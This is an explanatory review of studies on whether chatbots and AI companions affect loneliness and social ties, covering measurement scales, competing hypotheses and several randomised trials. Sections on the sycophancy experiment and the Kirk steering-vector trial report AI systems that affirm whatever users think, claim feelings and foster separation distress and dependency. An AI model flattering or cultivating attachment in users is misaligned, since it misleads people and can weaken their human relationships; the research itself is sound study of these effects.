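# Conversational AI, Social Bonds and Unequal AI Literacy

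## What weakened social bonds and unequal AI literacy mean

Conversational AI is software that holds an open-ended dialogue with a user in text or speech. Most people know it as a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers for any task but people use mostly for practical ones. An AI companion is a conversational AI designed or used mainly for company, friendship or romance. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied users of one such platform, Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and personas they create themselves. The two categories overlap because someone who uses ChatGPT to draft emails can also confide in it.

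OpenAI's weekly users grew from 900 million in late February (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*) to 1.2 billion in September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Concerns have also grown that people who talk to software will have weaker ties to one another, and that people who understand these systems poorly will suffer more of the harm.

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that efforts to teach it have mostly covered technical concepts and should also cover the psychological and social side of chatbot use. Unequal literacy could magnify a social risk because a user who does not know that chatbots tend to agree with people, or who believes a chatbot has real feelings, has less reason to compare its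 comfort and advice with what a friend would offer.

### Loneliness, contact, satisfaction and dependence

Social bonds are a person's ties to other people, and researchers judge them by contact, support, satisfaction and closeness. "Weaker bonds" can therefore mean a decline in any of these, though discussions of chatbots often conflate them.

In *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the painful feeling of a gap between the connections a person wants and the ones they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections. It estimates that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide.

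Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a 20-item questionnaire, though many studies use a shorter version. Oe and Tadaka (2023), in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, gave older people in Japan a three-item version, which asks how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer is scored from 1 (never) to 4 (always), so totals run from 3 to 12. Fang and colleagues used an eight-item version, whose scores correlate at 0.91 with those of the full scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*. Someone in a crowded household could strongly agree with one of its items, "People are around me but not with me".

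Oe and Tadaka measured isolation with the six-question Lubben Social Network Scale. Three questions ask how many relatives someone sees or hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and can talk to about private matters. The other three ask the same about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), for a total of 0 to 30. In *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a total below 12 counts as a sign of isolation because it means the person has, on average, fewer than two people for each question.

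Such a count responds slowly to change. Someone who still sees the same four friends every month, but for half as long, keeps the same Lubben score. Researchers who want to know whether chatbots reduce socialising therefore also need to ask how much time people spend with others and how many people they interact with. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used short daily surveys to ask participants how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising.

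Satisfaction with other people is also a separate matter, and studies usually ask participants to rate it directly. Commitment is closely related to satisfaction. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of the relational risks of AI companionship, lists a weakened willingness to maintain or invest in a relationship separately from isolation. A partner who has stopped making an effort may still be at the dinner table every night, so a measure of contact would miss the change.

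Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Fang and colleagues measured it by adapting questions about craving from a scale for dependence on other people. They distinguished it from problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life. A high dependence score is not in itself evidence that a person's friendships have suffered.

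Large surveys show that social isolation and loneliness often occur separately. Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020), in *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, sorted 30,079 Canadians aged 45 to 85 by whether they were isolated and whether they had felt lonely on at least three days of the past week. They found that 15.6% were isolated without being lonely, 6.7% were lonely without being isolated, and only 3% were both, so more than two thirds of the lonely people were not isolated. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose, and a single question is a rough measure of loneliness. About 18 months later, a third of those who had been only lonely showed high psychological distress, compared with 13% of those who had been only isolated.

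In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an AI system for three weeks. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which affirmed whatever they thought, and others to a neutral one. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The time they spent with other people did not measurably differ, so a study that recorded only time would have missed the effect on satisfaction.

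### Displacement, freed time and support

Researchers have proposed several ways in which conversational AI might change social life, and they point in opposite directions.

According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbot use replaces time or exchanges with other people. Researchers have long tested the same idea on the internet and social media. Someone who spends an evening talking to an AI companion, for example, can't spend that time with friends. Zhao and colleagues extend the hypothesis to practical uses. People can ask an assistant for help with a recipe or an idea instead of asking a parent or colleague. An assistant can also take over tasks that would have brought people together incidentally. Such small exchanges contribute to a sense of belonging, so losing them could leave people lonelier even if they never turned to the assistant for company.

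Zhao and colleagues also offer a rival hypothesis. If an assistant speeds up work or does it outright, its user gains time, and some of that time may go to family and friends. The hypothesis holds only if people actually work less and then spend the hours with others, not on more work or a screen. Researchers can check these two steps separately.

A third possibility is that chatbots support people. They could offer comfort, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard. They could also offer practice, if rehearsing a hard conversation or talking through a worry makes someone readier to approach other people. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, raise the opposite possibility, that people who rely on chatbots to manage their social interactions will lose the ability to handle those interactions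 without them. Their article calls for research and offers no data on this point.

The hypotheses make different predictions, with comfort and practice on separate rows because they disagree about contact:

| Hypothesis | Contact with other people as AI use rises | Loneliness as AI use rises | What happens when people give AI up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Rises | Contact recovers and loneliness falls |
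| Freed time | Rises | Falls | Working hours lengthen and contact falls |
| Comfort | Stays about the same | Falls, at least for a while | Loneliness rises |
| Practice | Rises after a delay | Falls | Little changes at first, because the skill remains |

Loneliness scores alone cannot show which hypothesis is right, because three of the four rows list the same predicted fall. Data on contact and working hours distinguish the hypotheses better. More than one hypothesis can also be true, for different people or at different times. A chatbot might comfort someone one evening but, over a year, replace the phone calls that would have kept a friendship going. A one-day study would detect the comfort but not the effect on the friendship.

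Ibrahim and colleagues' result fits none of the rows well. They propose that effortless understanding from an AI system raises the standard by which people judge one another, so friends seem less satisfying even when people see them as often as before. Keeler and Murphy similarly worry that other people may look less competent beside a chatbot.

### Study designs and effect sizes

Whether any of these accounts is right is a question about causes, and studies differ in how well they can answer it.

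In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. The groups are then similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a later difference between them is evidence that the assignment caused it. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Any later difference in loneliness between the groups could not simply reflect the kind of person who chooses to give up AI.

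Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. The study's findings about text and voice are therefore experimental, while its findings about heavy users are correlational. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes that all the groups shared, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

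An association means that two things tend to occur together. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. By surveying the same people again months later, researchers can establish which came first and adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but they can't adjust for factors they didn't ask about.

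A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause may produce its effect. Displacement is a claim about mediation, namely that chatbot use reduces time with people and that this loss lowers well-being. Zhang and colleagues tested this among Character.AI users and found that those more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. This is the pattern we would expect from displacement, but chatbot use and in-person time were measured in the same follow-up survey, so people who already had little company may equally have turned to the chatbot. Claims about mediation need caution even in a randomised trial, because researchers randomise the treatment but not the mediator.

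A moderator is a characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller for some people. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but daily minutes of AI use made no difference. AI literacy would be a moderator if the same amount and kind of chatbot use did more harm to people who understood AI less. That is a stronger claim than saying that people with low literacy use chatbots more or are lonelier to begin with.

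Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers often convert their results into standardised effects, which express a difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. For two groups, the usual figure is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The satisfaction gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, or a *d* of 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of about one point.

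Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th, assuming everyone else's score stayed the same. The change is also small in questionnaire terms. At the start of Fang and colleagues' study, participants averaged 2.22 on the four-point loneliness scale, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A tenth of that standard deviation is about 0.08 points per question, or about 0.6 points over eight questions, which is less than the effect of changing one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely".

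Many papers write standardised effects as β, but β does not always describe the same comparison. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, it is the whole difference between two groups. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, a β of −0.17 means that people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average tended to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time than average with others in person. Because the two βs describe different comparisons, the larger one does not show that companions do more harm than assistants.

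Results also come with a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps to distinguish these cases. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that any effect is small, while a wide one is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

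All of these figures are averages. A shift of −0.10 could come from nearly everyone becoming slightly less lonely, or from one person in ten improving by a full standard deviation while the other nine stayed the same. An improvement of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 16th.

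## Trials that gave people a chatbot for days or weeks

The most favourable evidence on AI companions comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They first collected App Store reviews and found that 19.5% of reviews for Replika, a popular AI companion, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% for ChatGPT. About nine in ten of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive. But reviews cannot show that an app made anyone less lonely, because people it didn't help may have left without writing one. The researchers therefore ran four experiments that randomly assigned participants to different activities.

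### Relief after a conversation

In April 2023, researchers asked online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and to rate their loneliness before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants chatted with "Jessie", a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Some of them knew that Jessie was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a person.

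| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie, known to be an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after a chat with either Jessie or another person. The fall after using YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups were too small to establish that a chatbot and a person are equally good, and the other person was a stranger doing the same paid task. People in the "nothing" group had to sit alone without a device, which made them lonelier, so almost any activity would have compared well with it. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited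 for failing a comprehension check, although the results held when they included those people.

A year later the same team tested whether the relief lasted. For seven days, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a new version of Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered details from earlier chats. A control group of 362 people only reported how lonely they felt. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant on all seven days. Scores after a session were significantly lower than the control group's on four days.

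This is good evidence that the chatbot relieved loneliness repeatedly, but weaker evidence that it reduced loneliness lastingly. The control group also became less lonely over the week, and the gap between the groups did not widen. The control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before a session, so its members seem to have begun each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot, probably because the previous day's relief had worn off. De Freitas and colleagues claim a benefit only at "the time scales of a day and a week".

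More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than out of the control group (14%). That could make the chatbot look better than it was if the people who disliked it left, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

In a third experiment, they asked why Jessie helped. Each of 1,381 people had one 15-minute session with one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One was Jessie, another was a formal assistant that discussed any topic but offered no emotional response, and the third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 points with the formal assistant, but did not change significantly with the limited chatbot.

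Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with attention, empathy and respect. Jessie scored 70.6 out of 100, the formal assistant 24.9 and the limited chatbot 11.5. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than how capable the chatbot seemed. However, people rated their loneliness and the chatbot in the same sitting, so a better mood may have made all their answers more favourable. The chatbots also differed in other ways. For example, the two assistants displayed "Processing your request, please wait" while composing a reply, whereas Jessie appeared to be typing. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the same language model eased loneliness about four times as much when instructed to be caring as when instructed to be formal.

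People who rate their loneliness before a chat might guess that the researchers expect an improvement and report one. In the fourth experiment, the team therefore asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had used the limited chatbot (*d* = 0.40).

Some benefits may last longer than a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students without it. Well-being is a broader outcome than loneliness, and an app designed for wellness may do things that an ordinary companion does not.

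### Four weeks with nine kinds of conversation

Fang and colleagues ran a longer trial with more people. For four weeks, 981 people used GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, non-personal or personal), which made nine groups. Besides loneliness, they measured social interaction with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

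In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, the researchers wrote that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness" (quoted in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The MIT Media Lab, where most of them work, adds in a summary that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. In the October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

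The revised reading is safer because a pattern that appears mainly among heavy users depends partly on how much people chose to talk, which was not randomly assigned. Each mode had about 330 users, which by a rough calculation gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The null result therefore makes a large advantage for either voice or text unlikely over four weeks, but the trial could have missed smaller differences.

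In every group, participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot and had more problematic use. This widely discussed finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. She talks to the chatbot for an hour every evening, avoids the friends she shared with her partner and scores as very lonely in the fourth week. The data would show heavy use and a bad outcome even if the chatbot had no effect on her or helped slightly. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the relationship ended later. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people talk to the chatbot, for instance five minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

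Heavier users also differed from other participants in ways that could have affected the results from the start. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as a social partner, showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The MIT Media Lab also reports worse effects among people who tended to become more attached in relationships, and describes all these links as correlations.

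The association runs the other way over a shorter period. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who sent more messages had a slightly larger drop in loneliness after the session. People may talk longer on a given evening because they are enjoying the conversation, but more over a month because they are having a hard time. Neither correlation shows how an extra half-hour of chat would affect a particular person.

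### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may still feel a strong pull towards a game that has stopped being fun. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether conversational AI can also separate the two.

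Two trials with 3,534 UK adults ran between April and June 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's activations (the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next) to push its replies in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and relationship-seeking and the other cool and relationship-avoiding. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 to +1. At +1 the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.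 At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 the vector had no effect.

The researchers steered the model instead of using a simpler written instruction to be warm or cold, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants could not easily change the treatment they received.

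Chance also decided whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

Participants rated how much they liked each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI. By the twentieth session, the gap was about 4 points. Engagement ratings for relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points a session, while those for relationship-avoiding AI rose at a similar rate. Boredom with a repetitive paid task can't explain both trends. Participants found the two kinds of AI equally helpful throughout.

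The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Those with relationship-seeking AI scored 6.04 points higher out of 100. Separation distress rose in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking AI, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the month, people also came to feel less understood by the AI. Repeated conversations with a relationship-seeking AI increased people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later.

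A behavioural test gave weaker support. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. People who had talked to it for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once, but they were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Within the month-long trial, relationship-seeking AI did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding AI.

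Liking and separation distress were both highest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, at about +0.5, and the most relationship-seeking AI put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. They placed the typical 2025 model at +0.28, which is closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to a neutral one.

The steering affected sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on the researchers' sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the steering increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. Participants who seemed to respond to the model's friendliness may therefore have been responding partly to its agreement with them.

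### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each participant's ratings of liking and wanting, then sorted people by whether each one rose or fell over the month. They did this to see whether the two moved in different directions within the same person, which averages do not show.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

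They describe the 23.0% who liked the AI less but wanted it more as showing signals of dependency. Relationship-seeking AI made this profile more common (odds ratio 1.28).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1.28 therefore does not mean that 28% more people are affected, and turning it into a number of people requires a starting share. Suppose that 21% of people with relationship-avoiding AI had the dependency profile, which fits the overall figure of 23.0%. The calculation is then:

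- Odds with relationship-avoiding AI: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
- Odds with relationship-seeking AI: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- Share with relationship-seeking AI: 0.340 ÷ (1 + 0.340) = 0.254
- Difference between the shares: 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044
- People exposed for each extra case: 1 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 23

Among 23 people, about six would have the profile if they used a relationship-seeking AI, compared with about five if they used a relationship-avoiding one. Epidemiologists call 23, the number of people per additional case, the "number needed to harm". The number was 11 when people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking AI were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

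"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers measured, because the profile depends only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose enjoyment fell by one has the same profile as someone who became seriously distressed. The profile isn't a diagnosis, and many people with it may never have had a problem. The evidence for the difference is also modest, with a *p*-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase.

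### Health after a month of conversation

If relationship-seeking AI met a real need, people might feel better after talking to it for a month. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connections at the start and end of the month, and combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health.

Relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on social or emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations for social health (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10) and 0.00 for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05), so an average benefit or harm of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Both groups talked to an AI, so the comparison tests the AI's manner, not whether people should use one. The social score also drew on the Lubben questions, which are slow to register change.

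People's mood was 2.5 points higher out of 100 straight after talking to the relationship-seeking AI than after talking to the relationship-avoiding AI, but the benefit shrank as the sessions went on. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar short-lived drop in loneliness. The daily improvements did not clearly add up to a lasting one in either study.

Discussing emotional and personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

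The single-session trial suggests that confiding in an AI does not make people feel worse. Compared with people who had talked to the AI once, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed their feelings had about the same. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help where the political ones did, which Kirk and colleagues describe as an opportunity cost. This explanation is tentative because people in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

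The month also changed what people believed about AI. Participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 14.5 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, but on average still placed it nearer to a tool. They were more likely to say that AI systems in general seemed conscious, by 11.0 points, and that they really were conscious or had feelings, by 4.9 points. A single session did not significantly change the belief that AI is really conscious. The chatbot someone uses can therefore be part of the reason they anthropomorphize AI.

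### Word games, a journal or another student

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The word-game group let the researchers test whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. Both activities involved typing alone on a device, and participants sent in screenshots to show that they had done them.

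Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with other people. The groups also did not differ in how much people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.10, which is what Zhao and colleagues found in their trial that took AI assistants away. The result counts against a large average effect of Replika over three weeks, whether good or bad.

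The one difference was that on days 7 and 14, people in the chatbot group were more likely to want company, support or someone to talk to. On day 7 they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for people playing word games. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Talking to Replika may have made people want more conversation, which could lead them towards friends, or it may have left them feeling that something was missing. The questions covered only whether people wanted someone, not whom they wanted.

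Guingrich and Graziano also studied how anthropomorphism might help explain a chatbot's effects on human relationships. They asked people how much they thought Replika had consciousness, feelings and other human qualities. People who wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised it more, but people who were lonelier did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported a bigger impact on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting a social impact.

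The paper presents this pathway as a possible cause for concern, but the people who saw Replika as most human mostly said that its impact was positive. The correlation between anthropomorphism and a favourable impact ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 over the three weeks. On the separate social health questionnaire, they scored no differently from anyone else. They may have noticed real changes that the questionnaire missed, or they may simply have liked the chatbot and given it credit.

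In the control group, people who attributed more human qualities to the word games also tended to say the games had affected their social lives more, although this link was weaker and significant only on day 7. Some people may just give higher ratings to whatever they are asked about. And since participants were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to see it as human, the analysis can't establish that anthropomorphism changed anyone's relationships.

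Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared texting a chatbot with texting a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones. Each student spent two weeks texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam or writing a one-sentence journal entry every day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and had instructions to listen, validate feelings and act as a supportive friend.

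Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media. It fell by around 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who kept a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but this had not made them less lonely when they answered the loneliness questionnaire on day 15.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages to one another. If receiving empathy were enough to reduce loneliness over two weeks, Sam should have done at least as well as a fellow student. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to a human partner. But nobody randomised who gave support, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

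A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, an opportunity the chatbot group didn't have. In Petrova (2026), *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, a third of the participants with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. Partners had also met briefly in person before they began texting. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with the beginning of a real acquaintance, not just two kinds of text message. That is a fair comparison for a university deciding how to help its new students, but it is less relevant to someone housebound who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

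This also helps explain why a chatbot matched a person in De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment but not here. Their participants talked to an anonymous worker for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues gave students two weeks to get to know someone at their own university, then asked about loneliness outside the conversation. A chatbot may be as good as a stranger for a short, pleasant conversation but a poor substitute for someone who might become a friend.

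Li and colleagues caution that their results do not show that chatbots harm people or make them lonelier. Most of the students in their trial were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and students have many chances to meet people. UBC quotes Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, as saying that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

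### Short trials and light use

None of these trials asked people to spend much time with a chatbot.

| Trial | Length | Use the researchers asked for | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long experiment | 7 days | 15 minutes a day | 105 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | 14 days | At least one exchange a day | Not fixed |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | At least 10 minutes a day | At least 210 minutes |
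| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | At least 5 minutes a day | At least 140 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | 100 to 200 minutes |

Ten minutes is about 1% of a 16-hour waking day. People can find that much time without seeing or calling others less, so the trials barely test the displacement hypothesis. They are better suited to detecting comfort than a gradual loss of friendship.

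The researchers also decided who would use a chatbot, as random assignment requires, and paid them for it. This makes the experience unlike ordinary use. People normally delete an AI companion they find dull, but a participant who wants the payment will keep using it. People who seek out a companion may get more comfort from it than participants who had no interest in one, or may become more dependent on it. An average across a general sample doesn't show which.

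Few participants in the general samples were already heavy users of AI for company. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, only 4% used it this way every day at the start. Serious harm to a small minority could therefore go undetected in the averages. If one person in 50 became worse off by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the uncertainty of even this large trial. Zhao and colleagues instead recruited only people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month.

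The models are also old. Apart from Replika, the chatbots ran on language models released between 2022 and 2024, and later ones may hold people's interest for longer. Kirk and colleagues found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. But more capable models do not necessarily reduce loneliness more. When De Freitas and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4 and added a memory, loneliness fell by 0.20 standard deviations in an average session, compared with 0.25 in the earlier experiment.

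## The trial that took AI assistants away

Zhao and colleagues paid daily ChatGPT users to stop using it. They ran the trial between May and July 2026 with 625 users in the United States, most of whom relied on ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. An OpenAI grant helped pay participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

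### Why remove an assistant

Researchers call this a deactivation experiment. It can detect effects that an experiment with new users would miss, because habits take time to form. Someone who has used an assistant for two years may have gradually stopped asking a colleague to look over a difficult email, but someone given a chatbot for a three-week study has had little time to change in that way. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026) that earlier experiments had looked at people starting to use AI, whereas "we wanted to understand the effects of sustained usage".

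Taking an assistant away does not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. If years of AI use had caused friendships to lapse, two weeks without it would not bring them back, and the trial would underestimate the harm. The trial could also overestimate the harm if people whose routines depend on an assistant ask others for help until they find another tool.

The control group also gave up AI, but for only one day. Zhao and colleagues took this idea from social media research. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid one group to leave a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and a control group to leave for only the first of those weeks. Everyone had agreed to deactivate and gone through the same steps, so the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. This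 makes it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hope for, and it should keep one group from dropping out much faster than the other. A minor drawback is that Zhao and colleagues compared 14 days without AI with one day rather than none.

### Two weeks without AI

Participants agreed to abstain for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to the two-week break and 319 to the one-day break, and balanced the groups on account age and intensity of use. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The extension could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to be honest about that.

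Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The main analysis compared everyone by assigned group, including those who didn't keep to their break, which would make a real effect look slightly smaller.

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the control group, in standard deviations. The last three rows come from short daily surveys.

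| Outcome | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people dealt with each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. The results for support and in-person contact remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The *p*-value for loneliness implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be nearly twice the estimate or close to zero.

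Zhao and colleagues' abstract reports that time spent socialising increased significantly. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap widened significantly from day to day. The gap in the number of people they dealt with also widened significantly, by 0.014 standard deviations a day, or about 0.2 over two weeks. If people had only been turning to others for help because their assistant was gone, the gap should have been largest at the start.

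Contact rose while working time barely changed, which fits the displacement hypothesis better than the freed-time hypothesis. However, the estimate for working time is imprecise, and people with fixed hours may have got less done rather than worked longer. The fall in loneliness is also evidence against the comfort hypothesis, though weak, because few participants used ChatGPT mainly for comfort.

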